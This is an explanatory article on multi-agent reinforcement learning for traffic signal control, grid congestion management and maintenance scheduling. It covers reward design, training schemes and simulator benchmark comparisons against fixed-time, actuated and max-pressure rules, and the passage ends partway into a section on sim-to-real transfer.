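# Learning agents in traffic control, electricity grids and infrastructure maintenance

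## Who decides in road traffic, power grids and maintenance, and how a controller learns

Many people and organisations take part in decisions about traffic signals, electricity grids and the upkeep of roads and bridges. They decide when a light turns green, how much power a solar park may feed into the grid, or in which month a crew closes a lane. These decisions often help some of the people who depend on the system at the expense of others. Engineers usually write rules for them or solve a planning model. Researchers have also trained controllers by *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that score well. When several such programs learn in the same system, the method is called *multi-agent reinforcement learning* (MARL).

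An *agent* is a program that observes part of a system and chooses actions for the part it controls, such as a traffic signal. A *stakeholder* is a person or body whose interests those actions affect, such as a bus passenger. An agent may act for one stakeholder or for a dozen who want incompatible things, and its designers have to decide which.

### Who has a stake

A road agency is responsible for the flow and safety of traffic across its network, while a town government is accountable to its own residents. Drivers on the main road want a long green light, while drivers on the side street and pedestrians waiting to cross want it to end. A full bus may also be in the same queue as cars carrying one person each.

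Ownership further divides control of traffic signals. In the Killeen-Temple region of central Texas, the regional planning organisation KTMPO (2022) counted 308 signals. State rules require municipalities with more than 50,000 people to run the signals on state roads within their boundaries, so Killeen and Temple time lights on roads the state owns. The army base at Fort Hood runs its own signals, which interact with its neighbours' signals at the edge of the base. *Cross-Jurisdictional Signal Coordination in Phoenix & Seattle* points out that a town could coordinate its lights alone only if every trip stayed inside it, which never happens.

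A typical conflict between neighbouring authorities is over cycle length, the time a signal takes to run once through all its phases. A group of cars can move smoothly from one signal to the next only if the signals' cycles match, but the cycle that suits a busy arterial in one town may keep pedestrians waiting in the next. The US Department of Transportation drew lessons from five regions in *Partner with neighboring agencies, either formally or informally, to address institutional challenges* (2007). Montgomery County in Maryland and the District of Columbia, for example, met informally and agreed on common cycle lengths for shared corridors in the morning and evening peaks.

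In electricity supply, the operator of the long-distance transmission grid and the operators of the local distribution grids have to keep every line within its limits. Generators want to sell what they can produce, owners of solar panels want to feed in when the sun shines, and consumers want reliable power at a low price. These aims conflict when a line is about to overload. Operators then use redispatch. *Redispatch*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, defines this as plants in front of the bottleneck reducing their output and plants behind it increasing theirs.

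According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Congestion management in Q4 2025 and the full year 2025* (2026), German grid operators cut solar output by 2,704 GWh in 2025, about 94% more than the year before, after almost 10 GW of new panels and an unusually sunny spring and summer. Across all renewables, the cuts came to 3.5% of generation. Owners of the curtailed plants received about €433 million in compensation, and operators ordered other power plants to produce 7,732 GWh more. Congestion management cost about €3.07 billion in total, most of which consumers pay through network charges. The Bundesnetzagentur estimates that it cost €784 million in the first quarter of 2026, down from €882 million in the same quarter of 2025. Solar owners, gas plant owners and households therefore have different reasons to care which plant an operator turns down.

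Maintenance involves an asset owner, usually a public authority, and the contractors who do the work. Users put up with the closures, and taxpayers fund the asset if it is public. Scharpff, Spaan and colleagues (2013), in *Planning under Uncertainty for Coordinating Infrastructural Maintenance*, modelled this arrangement using interviews with road and rail authorities and several large contractors. In their model, the authority cares about road condition, traffic flow and cost, while each contractor mainly cares about profit. These interests conflict because a contractor prefers to work in the weeks when its own crew and machines are cheapest, even if another contractor has closed the parallel road in those weeks and drivers lose time as a result. *Optimal Scheduling of Road Maintenance Jobs Considering Impact on Traffic Flows* (2026) also stresses that badly planned works can disrupt traffic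 across a whole network.

Scheduling maintenance well can save a lot of money. In the summer of 2012, the authorities in Essen, Germany, closed a segment of the A40 motorway completely for three months instead of following the default plan of working for two years with fewer lanes open. Scharpff and colleagues cite a press estimate that the closure avoided €3.5 million in congestion costs. It also lowered the building costs, and traffic on the parallel motorways hardly got worse. No single contractor would have had a reason to consider the savings to drivers.

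### How one controller learns

Every few seconds, the agent controlling a traffic signal receives an *observation*, such as the length of the queue on each approach and which approach has green. It then picks an *action*, either keeping the current green or switching. After traffic moves, the agent receives a *reward*, a single number such as the minutes vehicles have spent waiting since the last decision, counted as a negative. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In recent work it is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights. A *learned controller* is one whose policy came from this process.

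The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, which differs from taking the best reward available right now. Donatus, Ter and Udekwe (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, give the standard formula for this total, the *return*:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Whoever sets γ partly determines how the controller behaves. Suppose that holding back a group of cars adds 10 minutes of delay at once and saves 20 minutes three decisions later. With γ = 0.9, the saving counts for 0.9³ × 20, or about 14.6 minutes, so the agent should hold the cars. With γ = 0.5, it counts for only 2.5 minutes, so the agent should let them go.

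One widely used way to learn is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket is the difference between a better-informed estimate and the old one. The better-informed estimate is the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new situation s′. The learning rate α determines how far the old estimate moves towards it. Suppose the old estimate is −40, the reward is −12, the best next estimate is −20, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The better-informed estimate is then −12 + 0.9 × (−20) = −30, which is 10 higher than the old one, so the estimate rises by one tenth of that, to −39. The estimates start out arbitrary and become usable after many thousands of such corrections.

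Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, so that actions that led to better results than expected become more likely. Many of them train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the expected result. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method, limits how far a single update can change the policy.

Whatever the method, the agent has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action that looks inferior because its estimates may be wrong. Early in training, its choices are close to random. This is risky at a real junction or on a live power line, so researchers mostly train agents in simulators. For road traffic, Donatus and colleagues list SUMO, an open-source program that models individual vehicles, and CityFlow, which was designed to run fast on large networks of signals. A policy trained this way fits the simulated drivers, who may behave differently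 from real ones, and Donatus and colleagues list the transfer from simulator to street as one of the main obstacles to practical use.

### Two signals and one queue

The next example adds a second signal and uses invented numbers. Signal A is upstream of signal B on the same road, and a queue has built up at A. If A releases the queue, the vehicles at A lose 10 minutes in total, but they reach B on a road that is already full, and the vehicles there lose 60 minutes in total. If A holds the queue a little longer, the total delays are 25 minutes at A and 20 minutes at B.

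| Action at A | Delay at A | Delay at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Hold | 25 | 20 | 45 |

If the reward for agent A is minus the delay at its own junction, A learns to release, since −10 is better than −25. The total delay on the road is then 70 minutes. If both agents receive one *team reward*, minus the total delay, A learns to hold, since −45 is better than −70. Only the reward differs between the two cases. Ding and Pournaras (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, likewise explain that a signal that greedily clears its own queue can push congestion downstream, and that reducing congestion along the corridor may require some extra delay at one signal.

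A team reward gives A the right incentive, but for several reasons A will find it harder to learn from than when there is only one signal.

Each agent sees only part of the system. The detectors at intersection A measure the queue there and may give no information about the road at B. Researchers call this partial observation, and they usually model a cooperating team of such agents as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Memory helps because past observations can hint at what an agent cannot see. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that policies which react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history. But the number of possible histories grows quickly with each step, and so does the number of policies. An agent with two possible observations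 and two possible actions has 128 deterministic policies if it acts for three steps and about two billion if it acts for five. Two such agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ combinations of policies over five steps. Practical methods search far more efficiently than checking every combination, but they don't guarantee finding the best one.

The other agents also change while an agent learns. Suppose B adapts its timing during a period in which A mostly releases its queue. Once A has learned to hold, B's estimates no longer match the traffic it receives. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that an agent may treat the others as part of its environment if their policies stay fixed, but not if they are learning too. Amato adds that nobody yet knows under which assumptions independent Q-learners converge, or to what.

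Another difficulty is *credit assignment*, working out how much each agent's action contributed to a shared result. A change from −70 to −45 is easy to notice when A and B form a team of two, but in a city with a hundred signals, the same 25 minutes are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the rest of the traffic. Individual rewards do not remove the problem. Ding and Pournaras point out that on a congested corridor, an agent whose queue does not shrink cannot easily tell whether its own timing is at fault, upstream signals have sent too many cars, or the road ahead lacks capacity. It may then reinforce a useless action or overreact to congestion that a neighbour caused.

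Agents may fail to coordinate even when their estimates are correct. For example, a 60-second cycle and a 90-second cycle might work equally well for A and B, as long as both use the same one. Each agent then rates the two options as equal, so one could choose 60 seconds and the other 90. Amato describes this as a general problem for agents with individual Q-values. Montgomery County and the District of Columbia had a version of this problem and solved it by talking to each other.

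### Three ways to train a team

Researchers respond to these difficulties by choosing how much the agents may know about one another, during training and afterwards.

With *fully central* control, one program receives every observation and chooses every action. This avoids the problem of neighbours that change as they learn, because there are no separate learners. But the number of joint actions quadruples with each added signal, so ten signals with four possible phases each have 4¹⁰, or just over a million. A central controller also needs fast, dependable communication with every junction or substation, and if it fails, the whole system may fail.

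*Centralised training with decentralised execution* (CTDE) uses information about the whole system during training, typically in a simulator, where that information is readily available. After training, each agent acts only on its local information. One group of CTDE methods learns a value for the team and splits it into a part for each agent. The simplest, value decomposition networks (VDN), assumes that the team's value is the sum of the agents' values. In the two-signal example, the team's value is −45 if A holds and −70 if A releases. At the moment A chooses, B's part is the same for both options, so the difference of 25 must be credited to A's part. After training, A can choose correctly using that part alone.

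Treating the team's value as a sum of the agents' values is crude. A successor, QMIX, allows any combination in which the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. This covers more cases, but it still works poorly when the best action for one agent depends on what another does at the same moment, as in the choice between the 60-second and the 90-second cycle. Another group of CTDE methods, including multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), trains each policy with a critic that uses information from the whole system, and discards the critic after training.

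With *independent learning*, each agent learns from its own observations and treats the others as part of the environment. This works with any single-agent method and requires no central data collection. The drawback is the shifting environment described above. The literature does not always separate independent learning from individual rewards, and the two are easy to confuse. Donatus and colleagues describe independent agents as learning from their own local rewards, whereas Amato's independent agents all receive the team reward. The information available to an agent during learning is a separate design choice from its reward. An independent learner at A with a team reward has at least a reason to hold the queue, while a centrally trained agent has no such reason if its reward depends only on its own delay.

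CTDE is by far the most common of the three schemes, but it does not always perform best. Amato reports that, under mild assumptions, a critic with central information has no theoretical advantage over local critics, and that in practice it is often no better and sometimes worse, because it can receive more information than it can handle. Versions of independent PPO have outperformed many methods that are more complex. In the best-known of these results, though, all the agents shared one network during training, so they were not strictly independent.

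A simulator can give every agent all the data, but real organisations often cannot or will not, which is another reason the choice matters in infrastructure. Ding and Pournaras note that microgrids and substations may hold operating data that is sensitive or expensive to pool. They argue for training in which neighbouring agents exchange what they have learned, such as network weights, but not their raw data. They are proposing a research programme, and they concede that credit assignment becomes harder when no central trainer can compute what would have happened had one agent acted differently. Acting on local information alone also has a drawback, which researchers have measured for inspection and repair.

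### When two towns own the signals

If one city owns both signals in the example, it can adopt the team reward and save 25 minutes. If A belongs to one town and B to another, neither town is responsible for the total of 45 minutes. Town A's drivers would wait 15 minutes longer so that town B's drivers could wait 40 minutes less, and town A's government, which answers to its own voters, may well decline.

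If the towns can put a price on delay, B could pay A for holding. Any payment worth more than 15 minutes and less than 40 leaves both towns better off than a release would. With a payment worth 25 minutes, for example, A's net loss falls from 10 to 0 and B's from 60 to 45. The drivers in the longer queue at A don't benefit from this money unless their town spends it on them.

An authority with power over both parties could also charge A for the harm it does, as Scharpff and colleagues do with maintenance contractors. In their model, a contractor's profit is its revenue minus its own costs, a payment that depends on the condition of its roads, and a charge for the congestion its work adds for everyone else. The charge is the congestion cost with the contractor's work minus the cost without it. If the same rule applied to the signals, releasing would count as 50 minutes against A, its own 10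 plus the 40 extra at B. Holding would count as 25, so even an entirely selfish agent would hold.

Experiments by Scharpff and colleagues show that charges alone do not produce a coordinated plan. The researchers generated 60 small problems with two contractors, each responsible for one road. When each contractor planned without considering the other, total costs were much higher on average than under a central plan. When the contractors took turns revising their plans in response to each other, costs after three rounds were between those two levels. The jobs in these artificial cases always interfered with one another, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gap would be on a real network.

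A central plan depends on knowing what each contractor's work costs, and a contractor may lie about this. Scharpff and colleagues therefore add payments that make honesty each contractor's best strategy in expectation. This guarantee holds only if the plan is optimal, and they could compute optimal plans only for small cases, such as five contractors with three possible jobs each. A policy from reinforcement learning is an approximation, so they ruled out learning methods, which offer no guarantee against participants who deliberately manipulate the system.

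Neighbouring towns rarely have an authority above them that sets charges, so in practice they make agreements. The Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) manual *Coordinating Operations with Other Jurisdictions* requires a formal agreement if one jurisdiction sets the timing of another's signals, but none if they only synchronise their clocks. A single learned controller that ran state and town signals together would presumably need a formal agreement. Among the five regions the U.S. DOT reviewed, some relied on memoranda and others on monthly meetings, and smaller municipalities around Philadelphia preferred contracts that their lawyers had checked.

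### Whose reward and whose utility

Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, offer a classification that puts these arrangements in order. They start from the fact that a decision usually has results on several goals at once, such as cost and travel time, so that the reward is a list of numbers. A *utility function* turns this list into one number that expresses a stakeholder's preferences. It may be a weighted sum. It may also contain a threshold, for instance if a result below some minimum is worthless. (With anything other than a weighted sum, it also matters whether one averages the results before or after applying the utility function.)

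They then ask whether the agents share rewards or each receive their own and, separately, whose utility counts. The utility may be the team's, each agent's own, or set by *social choice*, where somebody taking an outside view decides how to weigh everyone's interests. In the table below, the maintenance tender and the auction are examples from Rădulescu and colleagues, and the others apply their scheme to signals and power plants.

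| | Shared utility | Individual utility | Social choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team reward** | One city runs both signals and wants the least total delay | Two towns look at the same delay figures and value them differently | A government sets how a maintenance tender weighs traffic delay against cost |
| **Individual rewards** | Left out as unrealistic | Rival power plants each pursue their own profit | An auction whose rules aim at a fair result for all bidders |

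Rădulescu and colleagues leave out one combination because agents that get different results end up with different utilities, even if they agree on what matters. For example, two towns that both care only about delay still disagree about the queue at A.

The two towns fit a special case that Rădulescu and colleagues single out, in which there is one goal per agent. Both towns see the pair of delays, 10 and 60 with the release or 25 and 20 with holding, and each cares first about its own. Neither option is better for both towns, so a rule that only excludes options that are worse for everyone can't decide between them. The towns could agree on a stronger rule that rejects any option if another has at least as good a total and spreads the delay more evenly. This rule would reject the release, because holding has a lower total delay and a more even split.

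A team reward with a shared utility is by far the most common setting in the research literature, according to Rădulescu and colleagues. It is also the easiest to train, but it assumes that whoever wrote the reward has already settled the conflict between the stakeholders. A reward of minus the total delay is not neutral, because it treats a minute at A as equal to a minute at B and gives pedestrians no weight if the detectors count only cars. If a minute at A instead counts for more than 8/3 of a minute at B, releasing the queue becomes the better action for the team. With a weight of 3, for example, releasing scores −90 and holding scores −95. The agents would cooperate perfectly under either weighting, but town B would lose 40 minutes when the queue is released.

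Scharpff and colleagues used fixed weights but name two objections to them. Someone has to express every goal in money, completely and accurately, and officials who have to defend a decision would often rather see the available trade-offs than receive one answer from a black box. Rădulescu and colleagues describe an alternative for such cases, the *coverage set*, which is a collection of policies that contains a best one for every utility function the users might have. People then choose among these policies after training, when they can see the consequences of each. If they represent different towns or firms, they still have to negotiate.

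## Traffic signals in simulation: learned controllers against simple rules

Traffic engineers have timed signals by rule for decades, so a learned controller is useful only if it does better than rules that already work. Researchers have mostly made this comparison in simulators. The gain they find depends heavily on which baseline rule they choose and which traffic they test.

### An intersection as an agent

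*Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (Ault and Sharon, 2021) describes a signal agent's usual action as choosing the next *phase*. A phase is a set of movements that can have green together without conflict, such as through traffic in both directions on the main road.

Studies differ in how much traffic data they give the agent. Some assume detectors that report the number, speed and waiting time of all vehicles within 200 metres. Others give the agent only the length of the stopped queue in each lane, or only the time the first vehicle in line has waited.

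The reward varies too. Drivers care about travel time, but Wei, Chen and colleagues point out in *PressLight* (2019) that the effect of one decision at one signal is hard to see in the length of a whole trip. Researchers therefore use quantities they can measure at the intersection after each decision, such as queue length or waiting time. If the reward is minus the number of queued vehicles, a car that has waited ten minutes on a side street lowers the next reward no more than a car that has just stopped. If the reward is minus the accumulated waiting time of the vehicles present, the car on the side street lowers it further with every decision, which gives the agent more reason to let that car go.

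The policy does not control the yellow light. In Ault and Sharon's set-up, the agent chooses a phase every ten seconds, and if the phase changes, the simulator shows yellow for the first three seconds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) also enforces minimum green times. Its agent scores each of eight possible pairs of movements, and the program lowers the score of any pair that would break the timing rules until its probability is practically zero. A fixed rule like this, outside the learned policy, that blocks or changes an action before it takes effect is called a *safety guard*. It prevents even an untrained agent that chooses at random from skipping a yellow or ending a green too early.

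### Fixed-time, actuated and max-pressure control

A fixed-time controller repeats a schedule that engineers worked out from past traffic counts, usually a different one for different times of day. If neighbouring signals have the same cycle length, engineers can also set the *offset*, the time between the start of green at one signal and at the next. The right offset creates a green wave, in which a group of cars meets one green after another.

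An actuated controller uses detectors to give each phase a minimum green and extend it while vehicles keep arriving, up to a maximum. Adaptive systems such as SCATS and SCOOT continually adjust cycle lengths, green times and offsets across a network. Kwesiga and colleagues describe actuated control as the prevailing practice and criticise the many studies that compare a learned controller only with a fixed schedule.

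Max-pressure control is a simple rule from transport research that also needs no training. The *pressure* of a movement is the number of vehicles on the lane it leaves minus the number on the lane it enters. The controller multiplies each movement's pressure by the rate at which its vehicles can flow, adds up the results for each phase, and gives green to the phase with the highest total. In the following invented example, all movements have the same flow rate.

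| Movement | Vehicles queued | Vehicles on the road ahead | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-south, first | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| North-south, second | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| East-west, first | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| East-west, second | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The north-south phase has a pressure of 4 and the east-west phase a pressure of 9, so max pressure gives east-west the green, although only 12 vehicles are waiting there against 20 on the north-south road. The east-west vehicles have room on the roads ahead, while the north-south vehicles would join roads almost as full as the ones they leave. A rule that serves the longest queue would give north-south the green instead. Max pressure would do so only if north-south vehicles could flow more than 2.25 times as fast as east-west vehicles.

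In the earlier example of signals A and B, this rule would tend to hold the queue at A because the road to B is already full. The rule needs only a count of the vehicles on the road between them, not a message from B or a shared reward.

Wei and colleagues explain that max pressure is also guaranteed in theory to keep queues from growing without limit, as long as demand is low enough for some signal plan to serve it. The original proof treats queued vehicles as having no length, so a queue can never block the previous intersection. The rule is greedy, since it picks the best phase for the present moment without planning ahead.

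### Pressure as a reward

PressLight, built by Wei and colleagues, also uses pressure, but its agent learns which phase to choose. The reward is minus the pressure of the whole intersection, which they define as the sum of the absolute pressures of all movements, whether or not they have green. They divide each vehicle count by the capacity of its lane. If all lanes have the same capacity, this step is unnecessary, and the reward in the example is −(2 + 2 + 6 + 3) = −13.

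Suppose that the next green lets two vehicles out of each queue it serves, and that nothing else moves. If north-south gets green, its movements go from 12 and 10 to 10 and 12, and from 8 and 6 to 6 and 8. The differences only change sign, so the reward stays at −13. If east-west gets green, its movements go to 5 and 3, and to 3 and 4. Their absolute pressures fall to 2 and 1, and the reward rises to −7. An agent trained on this reward will therefore learn to prefer east-west here, as max pressure does, but it also learns from what happens several decisions later, which max pressure does not.

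Pressure measures how unevenly vehicles are spread, which is only indirectly related to how long people wait. If twenty cars are queued behind a road that already holds twenty, the pressure is zero even though nobody is moving. Wei and colleagues argue that minimising pressure also minimises travel time under certain conditions, and in their experiments pressure and travel time fell together during training.

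The PressLight paper also tested how much the reward contributes. On a simulated main road with six intersections and heavy, steady traffic, an agent with PressLight's observations but a conventional mixed reward reached an average travel time of 200 seconds. Replacing the reward with pressure reduced this to 160 seconds. In heavy traffic with a peak, the same change reduced the average less, from 196 to 185 seconds.

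Max pressure itself took 262 seconds in the steady case and 226 in the peaked one. PressLight also had the shortest times on all six real-road datasets, including 92 seconds against 223 on Beaver Avenue in State College, Pennsylvania. However, the fixed-time plan gave every phase 15 seconds and set the offsets at random, which no engineer would do on a main road. On Qingdao Road in Jinan, China, max pressure took 567 seconds, the fixed plan 317 and PressLight 55. Gaps this wide suggest that the rules suited the road badly, so they are weak evidence that PressLight would beat a carefully timed plan.

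PressLight was also tested on uniform one-way traffic, where a green wave is known to be optimal, and it matched the green wave. Its agents had no instruction to coordinate, and each observed only the lanes entering and leaving its own intersection. They still settled on an offset of about 30 seconds between neighbouring signals, the time a car takes to drive one 300-metre block at 10 metres per second.

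### Independent and coordinating agents in Cologne and Ingolstadt

By 2021 researchers had presented several methods as the best available, but had tested them on different road networks, often ones made for the purpose. Ault and Sharon built a common test, RESCO, from traffic models that transport researchers already used for two German cities, Cologne and Ingolstadt. Each city provides three tasks: a single intersection, a corridor and a congested region. The layouts are irregular, unlike the neat grids in much of the earlier work.

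They compared four learned controllers with a fixed-time plan, max pressure and a greedy rule that serves the approach with the most vehicles. Two of the learned controllers use independent learning, one with deep Q-learning (IDQN) and one with PPO (IPPO). The other two were built to coordinate. MPLight uses pressure as its observation and reward, and all its intersections share one neural network. FMA2C adds a layer of managers, each of which sets goals for the agents in its region. The table gives the average delay per vehicle in seconds.

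| Task | IDQN | IPPO | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingolstadt, single | 21.5 | 19.9 | 28.3 | 25.4 |
| Ingolstadt, corridor | 31.2 | 30.7 | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| Ingolstadt, region | 59.6 | 67.7 | 78.2 | 90.4 |
| Cologne, single | 26.1 | 55.1 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| Cologne, corridor | 24.0 | 22.1 | 83.7 | 25.4 |
| Cologne, region | 22.1 | 21.5 | 60.4 | 33.3 |

An independent learner had the lowest delay on every task. But the coordinating methods had done well on the two artificial sixteen-intersection grids that Ault and Sharon used to check their code. FMA2C beat IDQN by 44% on one, and MPLight beat max pressure by 11% on the other. A method's ranking on a grid was therefore a poor predictor of its ranking on a real street plan. Ault and Sharon suspect that MPLight's performance suffers because one shared network has to control intersections with very different shapes.

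The table shows each method's delay in its best training episode, which favors methods that improve and then get worse. MPLight reached 78 seconds in the Ingolstadt region in episode 64, but its delay later rose above 200 seconds. IPPO was also unstable. Over the last ten episodes, IDQN beat every other learned controller on all tasks except the Cologne region. A city would have to install one particular policy, so stability matters more than the best result during training.

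Ault and Sharon's later paper, *Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Applied to Multi-intersection Traffic Signal Control*, compares nine general-purpose multi-agent methods on the four tasks with several intersections. Independent learners again did better overall. In the Ingolstadt region, where signals can be far apart, only independent methods learned a stable policy. VDN, which splits a team's value into a sum of individual agents' values, came close to the best result in the smaller Cologne region, while QMIX failed on all four tasks.

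This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coordination, because RESCO's IDQN agents also had local rewards and a network designed for traffic data, while the general-purpose methods usually give all agents one global reward. The researchers attribute IDQN's lead over the other independent learners mainly to its rewards and network. They also kept the default settings of the general-purpose methods, and they think QMIX might have worked with better ones.

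None of the learned controllers improved on the fixed-time plan in the Cologne corridor, and this result is harder to explain away. The corridor's signals are close together, and according to Ault and Sharon, it poses the most difficult coordination problem of the four.

### How much the baseline and the simulator matter

*LibSignal* (Mei, Lei and colleagues, 2022) tested the same controllers on the same roads in two simulators, SUMO and CityFlow. It used two fixed-time baselines, with 10 or 30 seconds of green per phase. At a single intersection in Cologne, simulated in SUMO, the average travel time was 257 seconds with the 10-second baseline, 109 seconds with the 30-second baseline, 57 seconds with max pressure and 50 seconds with IDQN, a learned controller. IDQN therefore cut travel time by 81% compared with the 10-second baseline, 54% compared with the 30-second baseline, and 12% compared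 with max pressure. The better green time also depends on the road network. On a grid of sixteen intersections, the 10-second baseline did much better than the 30-second one.

This may also explain why RESCO and LibSignal seem to contradict each other about the Cologne corridor. In RESCO, no learned controller could beat a plan that came with the traffic model and has timings specific to each intersection. LibSignal includes a Cologne network with three signals, which seems to be the same corridor, since IDQN's average travel time is 59 seconds in one benchmark and 60 in the other. In LibSignal, the fixed plans took 108 and 118 seconds, so IDQN appears to win easily.

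Mei and colleagues write that Q-learning methods outperformed the traditional rules every time. Their own figures for the three-signal network contradict this, and the order of the methods changes with the simulator:

| Average travel time in seconds | CityFlow | SUMO |
|---|---|---|
| Max pressure | 56.6 | 59.6 |
| IDQN | 69.6 | 60.2 |
| IPPO | 57.2 | 70.1 |
| PressLight | 53.4 | 77.1 |
| MPLight | 52.9 | 96.1 |

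MPLight was the fastest of these five in CityFlow and the slowest in SUMO. Max pressure was the best in SUMO and close to the best in CityFlow. Some of the learned controllers might have caught up with more training, since Mei and colleagues stopped after 200 rounds and IPPO in particular learns slowly. But the simulators also model traffic differently, with vehicles sometimes slowing down at random as they approach a signal in SUMO but not in CityFlow. A lead of a few seconds in one simulator is therefore poor evidence that one method is better than another.

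### A retimed baseline and unfamiliar demand

Few comparisons treat the baseline as fairly as the one by Kwesiga and colleagues. They compared PPO agents with an actuated controller at a simulated intersection of a main road and a smaller cross street. They used standard engineering software to optimise the controller's timings separately for each traffic pattern they tested. The agents had the same minimum green and clearance times as the controller.

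On a traffic pattern the agents had trained on, their reductions in delay compared with actuated control ranged from 11% for through traffic on the main road to 32% for through traffic on the cross street. These gains are much smaller than those over a crude fixed plan, but they would still matter at a busy intersection.

Kwesiga and colleagues then tested their agents on traffic patterns not used in training. They had trained one agent on pattern A alone and another on patterns A, B and C. They scored the difference between two patterns from 0, for identical, to 1. On pattern E, which differs from A by 0.22, both agents still beat actuated control for most movements. On pattern D, which differs from A by 0.60, the agent trained only on A caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic, both straight ahead and turning left. The agent trained on three patterns still beat actuated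 control for most movements.

Variety in training evidently helped, though the results took about 1,250 simulated hours to level off instead of 500. But pattern D was also closer to the second agent's training traffic, because it differs from B by only 0.35. How that agent would cope with traffic unlike anything in its training is still unknown.

The second agent did slightly worse than actuated control on two left turns that only 60 vehicles an hour used. Its reward adds up the delay of all vehicles, so it can gain by making a few drivers wait for the benefit of many.

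The researchers also tested only demand between 50% and 105% of the intersection's capacity. In lighter traffic, the minimum green times largely determine the timing, and in heavier traffic most phases run to their maximum under either controller. A learned policy has little room to improve on actuated control in those conditions, so the average gain over a whole day would probably be smaller than in the tests.

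### Changed turning ratios

The share of vehicles that turn can also change, and it largely determines how a signal should divide its green time. If this share never varies in training, an agent can do well by memorising a schedule and ignoring what it observes.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, tried to prevent this by randomly varying the turning shares in every training episode. They multiplied each share by a random factor near 1 and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. For example, shares of 20% left, 70% straight and 10% right with factors of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.0 become about 25%, 65% and 10%.

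They tested this on a model of five closely spaced signals on Zhongzheng East Road in Taoyuan, Taiwan. The agents trained on a peak hour with about 4,800 vehicles. The researchers then tested them on the same hour and on a late-evening hour with about 1,800. The baselines were max pressure and a fixed plan optimised for green waves. All the agents in this table also saw the traffic at neighbouring signals:

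| Average travel time in seconds | Peak hour | Evening hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time plan | 384 | 129 |
| Max pressure | 266 | 127 |
| Agents trained on constant turning shares | 250 | 130 |
| Agents trained on varied turning shares | 231 | 124 |

In the evening, the agents trained on constant shares did slightly worse than both rules. With varied training, the agents beat both rules, but their lead over max pressure was less than 2%, compared with 13% in the peak hour. Agents that observed the whole corridor led by almost 6% in the evening, but this design becomes impractical as the network grows.

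A seemingly minor choice, the size of the timing changes the agent could make, affected evening travel time more than whether the controller was learned or rule-based. To meet drivers' expectations, Huang and colleagues keep the phases in a fixed order and let the agent only lengthen or shorten the next green, by 1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds. When they changed the permitted steps to 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds, the evening travel time rose from 124 to 158 seconds, far longer than under the fixed plan.

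Their results also differ from Ault and Sharon's on central training. Huang and colleagues compared MAPPO, whose critic sees all five signals during training, with independent PPO, using the same observations and varied training for both. In the peak hour, MAPPO took 231 seconds and independent PPO took 298, which is worse than max pressure. Because only the critic differed, this comparison isolates the effect of central training better than the ones on RESCO. But it covers a single corridor where the signals affect one another strongly, and the disadvantage of independent learners may be smaller where signals are far apart.

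### Training on the hardest traffic

A researcher can look for the traffic that a controller handles worst instead of varying traffic at random. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025) trained a second program to do this. Every ten simulated minutes, it observes the average speed and density at each intersection and mixes several demand patterns into the traffic for the next ten minutes. Its reward is the resulting total waiting time, so it learns to create congestion. The signal agents then continue their training on this traffic.

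On a grid of nine intersections with distances taken from central Athens, the extra training shortened average queues by 21% to 69%, depending on the demand pattern. On a pattern based on Sioux Falls that neither version of the agents had seen, queues were 42% shorter. The original agents had trained only on evenly spread traffic, so some of the gain may come from more training on more varied traffic rather than from the opponent.

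A larger study from the same group, *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (Pei, Borger and colleagues, 2026), removes part of this doubt. The original agents had already trained on all eleven demand patterns, and the opponent kept learning so it could find new weaknesses as the agents improved. On a model of 30 signals in Monaco, the extra training reduced average queues by 29% to 79% for four learning methods. All four also performed better on the city's actual traffic pattern, which the researchers had left out of the training.

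The methods that performed worst before the extra training improved most. Independent Q-learning reduced its average queue from 124 vehicles to 26, a 79% reduction that partly reflects how poorly its original policy performed. MA2C, in which neighbouring agents share information about their policies, went from 19 to 14, so its average queue was shorter before the extra training than independent Q-learning's was after it.

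Neither study includes a rule-based controller, so the results cannot show whether the retrained agents would beat max pressure or a good actuated system. The 2026 study leaves for future work both a comparison with adaptive systems already in use and a test of whether longer training alone would have improved the original agents.

### Changing the simulator and losing sensors

In *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Turnau, Da and colleagues (2025) imitated the move from simulator to street by training agents in CityFlow and testing them in SUMO. To represent rain and snow, they made the vehicles in SUMO accelerate and brake more gently and start more slowly.

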